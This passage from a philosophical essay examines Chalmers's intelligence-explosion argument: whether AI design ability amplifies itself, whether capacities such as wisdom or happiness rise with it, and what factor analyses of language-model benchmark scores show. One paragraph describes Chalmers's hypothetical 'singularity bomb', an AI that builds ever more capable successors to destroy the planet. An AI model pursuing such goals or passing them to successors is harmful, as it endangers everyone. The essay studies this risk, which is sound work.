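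Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not require better algorithms. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us, and speed and numbers alone might produce it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson model a similar kind of growth, because in both cases the amount of intellectual work increases but the intelligence of each worker need not.

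Another commentator, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, argued that the series must stop because an ordinary computer can never create a system that computes more than a Turing machine can. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within the limits of a Turing machine, and that Bringsjord gives no reason to think people are near the top of that range. This seems right, because a limit on which functions a system can compute still leaves a great deal of room for systems that are better at research.

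The parody about "superteachers", who teach even better teachers, is harder to dismiss because it has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers doubts that a 10% better teacher produces 10% better pupils, and suggests that the limits of the human brain may inevitably bring diminishing returns. He says a defender of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI is different in these respects. The obvious difference is that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while designers can change the whole machine. But designers limited to the same chips and data are in a position more like the teacher's.

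### Evidence from current AI systems

Thorstad's doubt about whether Turing's machines had any design capacity does not apply to current AI systems, which do a growing share of AI research. The remaining question is whether the better systems are proportionately better builders. To test this directly, researchers would have to give two successive systems the same chips, data and time, with the same amount of human help or none, then compare the best successor each could build. If the newer system was 10% better than the older one, its successor would have to be at least 10% better than the older system's successor. The result would only be a minimum for what each system can build, because a system might do better on another attempt.

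Benchmarks don't provide this comparison, because they measure what a model can do, not what it can build. People, earlier models and a growing stock of chips all help produce each new model, so scores could keep rising steadily even if the models' own contribution had diminishing returns.

Combining many measurements does not solve this problem. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, collects results from many benchmarks and relies on the overall trend, while accepting that each benchmark has flaws. That is reasonable when the flaws differ, but benchmarks of task performance share one flaw, which is that they don't measure the quality of the successor a system could build. Clark also thinks that, if scaling trends continue, people should prepare for models creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new lines of research.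 Such models would match people at this work, but strict tracking also depends on how much better each later generation is at building the next.

The amount of AI research done by AI systems does not measure strict tracking either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note that AI labs increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. This suggests that the systems have become more useful, but a company can also hand over more work because it has become more willing to. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, making half of the research process instantaneous would only double its overall speed if the rest stayed the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that more AI participation does not demonstrate recursive improvement, which requires the gains from one cycle to increase the capacity for further gains.

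*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that changing one component of a system need not improve its general research ability. An experiment in which AI systems tried to invent a better training method would therefore be closer to the direct test than a coding benchmark is, but a training method is only one component of a successor.

Researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If AI systems improve more slowly at this than at coding, their judgement could limit the pace of research, unless they can make up for poor choices by running many more experiments.

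## Would the capacities people care about rise too?

Suppose programming ability amplifies itself, and after 49 generations of 10% gains the newest systems program a hundred times as well as people. They might still be no better than people at science or at making peace. This is Chalmers's correlation obstacle. He thinks many or most of the capacities people care about do not amplify themselves, so those capacities will explode only if they rise along with one that does.

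In *The Singularity*, Chalmers says that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom. He also says that a link to a self-amplifying capacity is perhaps easier to believe for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He doesn't explain this second contrast, but his idea that two capacities might amplify themselves jointly suggests a reason. Designing AI involves forming hypotheses and running experiments, so a line of designers would probably stall if it never got better at science, but it might do very well without getting happier.

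On this reasoning, the capacities most likely to rise are those that help to build AI, whether or not people want more of them. A system that understands software well enough to improve it can probably also attack it, but building AI does not obviously require skill at making peace.

### Restricting the claim to one type of system

One of Chalmers's answers is that H need only rise with G within some type of system, such as a family of architectures.

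If the type were defined as "systems whose scientific ability rises with their programming ability", nobody could tell whether a machine belonged to it until the machine's descendants existed. To know in advance, engineers would need a description they could check, such as an architecture or a training method, and a reason to think that systems fitting the description have the correlation.

People have the most evidence about how abilities correlate in human minds, which might be a reason to prefer emulations of human brains. But systems based on human brains are unlikely to be the ones that go furthest. Chalmers doubts that emulation can go far enough by itself, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. He also suspects that enhancing brains while keeping their biological core would be at best a first stage of an intelligence explosion.

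Designers would also have to keep to the type of system in which the capacities people care about rise with the ones being improved. Suppose programming ability grows by 10% per generation in an architecture where wisdom rises with it, and by 15% in one where wisdom stays the same. After 20 generations, programming ability would be about 7 times its starting level in the first architecture and about 16 times in the second, so a designer that cared only about programming would choose the second.

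### Creating what the designer lacks

Chalmers's other answer is that G only has to correlate with H′, the capacity to create systems with H. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, but their machine did in 1997. Similarly, a great designer need not be happy to create happy systems. Chalmers finds it "somewhat more plausible" that design capacity correlates with the ability to create happy systems than with happiness itself. The happy systems could be the designer's successors or "offshoots" outside the main line. Offshoots make the answer stronger because they don't have to be good designers.

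But skill at designing programmers might not carry over to designing happy systems. Deep Blue's engineers could see whether their machine was winning more games, and a designer of programmers can run the programs they write. Happiness is much harder to check, because a system that behaves as if it were happy may not be. Chalmers can set aside whether AI systems are conscious only because he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suggest that any correlation between intelligence and sentience might be absent in AI, in which case even a very intelligent descendant might have no feelings.

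Suppose, though, that better designers are better at creating happy systems, so that H′, the capacity to create such systems, rises with G. Some designer would still have to choose to create them, whereas if happiness itself rose with G, anyone who built a system with enough G would get a happy system whether they wanted one or not. Chalmers acknowledges this and counts a failure to use the capacity as a manifestation obstacle. His answer therefore turns part of the correlation obstacle into a motivational one.

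It also broadens the condition "absent defeaters." In the original argument, a defeater stops systems from creating intelligent systems. Now the condition must also exclude designers who keep building better designers and never build anything else.

This is awkward for Chalmers, who considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. According to Awret, he also leans towards the view that values are largely independent of intelligence. If so, designers won't want to create happy systems just because they are better at designing. Chalmers's extreme example is a "singularity bomb", an AI+ that wants above all to destroy the planet and creates ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one succeeds. Its descendants might know how to create happy systems but not want to.

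People might be able to prevent this by choosing the first systems' values. Chalmers thinks that if we create systems that value scientific progress, it will be natural for them to create successors that value it too. The same might work for happiness, but only if each generation passes the value on, which a correlation between abilities would not ensure.

Chalmers concludes that the extent of the correlations is an open question, but he suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make any explosion "an interesting one". This is a modest claim, because an explosion in the ability to design weapons would be interesting even if nothing else improved. It is far weaker than the claim that an explosion would produce I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

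### Understanding, bodies and culture

Several commentators in the 2012 symposium doubted that machine intelligence would include what matters in human intelligence. Awret reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought consciousness was crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, argued that a brain is inseparable from its environment and that an AI system confined to a virtual world would lose much of its capacity. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn argued that information depends on its context, which makes intelligence harder to define. Chalmers takes their respective concerns to be understanding, embodiment and culture.

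In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that AI systems can have embodiment and culture. A system could have a robotic body and live among other intelligent systems, or people could simulate its physical and cultural surroundings, though he admits that this may take more resources. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason for this is that values require a rich environment, and that an AI system could have one.

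If every system in the series has a body, embodiment is part of the type of system and doesn't have to amplify itself. Better-coordinated robots don't have to build better-coordinated robots, for example. But some other capacity still has to amplify itself among systems with bodies, and this could be slower than among systems without them, because a robot that learns by handling real objects has to wait for them to fall, roll or break.

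Understanding, by contrast, has to amplify itself, because Chalmers puts it in the place of intelligence. It plausibly does if understanding means being able to explain and predict things, since designers need to do both. But Greenfield connected understanding with consciousness. If understanding includes being conscious, Chalmers would have to explain why more understanding makes a system better at building conscious systems.

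Thorstad names Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz as doubting that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and calls such concerns well taken but controversial. Chalmers's 2012 defense of the explosion argument against Prinz doesn't discuss general intelligence. It discusses whether we live in a simulation and whether we will destroy ourselves. Chalmers had already restated the argument in terms of G and H so that it didn't need the concept of general intelligence. But without general intelligence, no single trait connects the capacities people care about, so each capacity H must be linked to G separately.

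Chalmers told Daniel Dennett that even a human-centred measure of intelligence would capture something people care about. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure, which might better identify capacities that amplify themselves. But someone would then have to show that people should care about what it measures.

### Narrow and broad capacities

Chalmers does not discuss a more general tension between his two premises. The narrower G is, the easier it is to believe that it amplifies itself, but the harder it is to believe that much else will rise with it.

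The efficiency of AI software is a narrow candidate for a self-amplifying capacity. Researchers can state the condition under which it would amplify itself and estimate whether that condition holds. But more efficient software need not make anyone better at settling a war. Chalmers accepts a similar point about AI systems whose capacities people deliberately limit, saying that any intelligence explosion involving them would be "correspondingly limited".

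One broad candidate for a self-amplifying capacity is general intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel define as how well a system uses information to reach many different goals in many different settings. This includes making peace and doing science, so little further correlation with the capacities people care about seems necessary. But it would be very hard to show that a system 10% better at all of this could build another that was 10% better again. Some goals depend on slow experiments or on people's cooperation, and a designer might not know how to make a system better at reaching them.

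Even a broad measure may not guarantee much about its parts. Suppose G combines ten abilities that all start at 100, and nine of them grow by 10% per generation while peacemaking stays at 100. If G is the average of the ten, it rises about 96-fold in 49 generations, although the systems are no better at making peace. If G is the lowest of the ten scores, it stays at 100. G can then rise above 100 only if all ten abilities improve, so the slowest ability can hold it back. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh such abilities, and that for any formula, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

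The most promising candidates are probably somewhere in between. A capacity that combined programming with scientific reasoning would include something people care about, and designers would use both parts, but it would not obviously bring wisdom or happiness.

### Do abilities rise together in current AI models?

The tension would matter less if abilities in AI systems generally rose together, since an increase in a narrow G would then come with increases in other abilities. Researchers can test for this with factor analysis, which checks whether a few hidden variables, or factors, account for the differences between models' scores on many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 language models and ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores, and every benchmark is strongly related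 to it.

One dominant factor or component also appears in other analyses, including *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds the same pattern in tests of creativity.

| Analysis | Sample | Method | Variance explained by the leading factor or component |
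|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | principal axis factoring | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | principal component analysis | 90% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | the WILD dataset of benchmark results | principal components, compared with random data | almost 70% |
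| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 creative domains | one-factor extraction | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | the scores behind its index of AI capabilities | principal component analysis | about half |

These are large shares. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40–60% as the typical figure for general intelligence in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a great deal of information when abilities correlate only weakly. The correlations on benchmarks like these are mostly strong, so a single scale loses less information than their argument might suggest.

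But the result depends on which tests and models researchers choose. The *ADELE technical blog* gives this as a reason why one earlier study found a single general factor and another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The leading component can also weaken. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, its share of the variance falls from 90% to 77% on one set of benchmarks and from 92% to 64% on another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a share of 75% and treats it partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

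Particular abilities can be weakly correlated even when there is a strong general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, is only 0.04. This is close to Chalmers's example of programming ability that grows alone. It is weak evidence, since some of the correlations rest on as few as five models, and a test on which most models score near the maximum would correlate poorly with anything. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds one general factor, but after controlling for that factor, models that do better on a common-sense test tend to do worse on a test of truthfulness.

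Most of these benchmarks use text, so they don't show whether skill at controlling a body rises with the other abilities, which is the part of the question closest to Heylighen's worry.

The analyses also compare models from different years, which makes correlations look stronger. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 within a category, but warns that sparse data covering a long period will push correlations up, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Test scores are also imperfect measures of ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses how errors in the tests, or test questions that end up in the training data, can distort scores.

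None of these analyses measures how well a model can build its successor, so they show correlations among possible Hs, not between G and H. They also leave out peacemaking, wisdom and happiness. Even a perfect correlation among current models would not establish loose tracking, because loose tracking also concerns systems far more capable than any researchers have tested.

Whether the pattern continues that far depends on what causes it. One cause may be model size. In the study that found three factors, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Another cause may be that developers want models that are good at many things and train them to be. In that case the correlations are partly evidence for H′, because they show that human designers can create systems with many abilities and choose to do so. If future AI systems trained their successors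 only to design AI, this cause would disappear, and some of the correlations might too.
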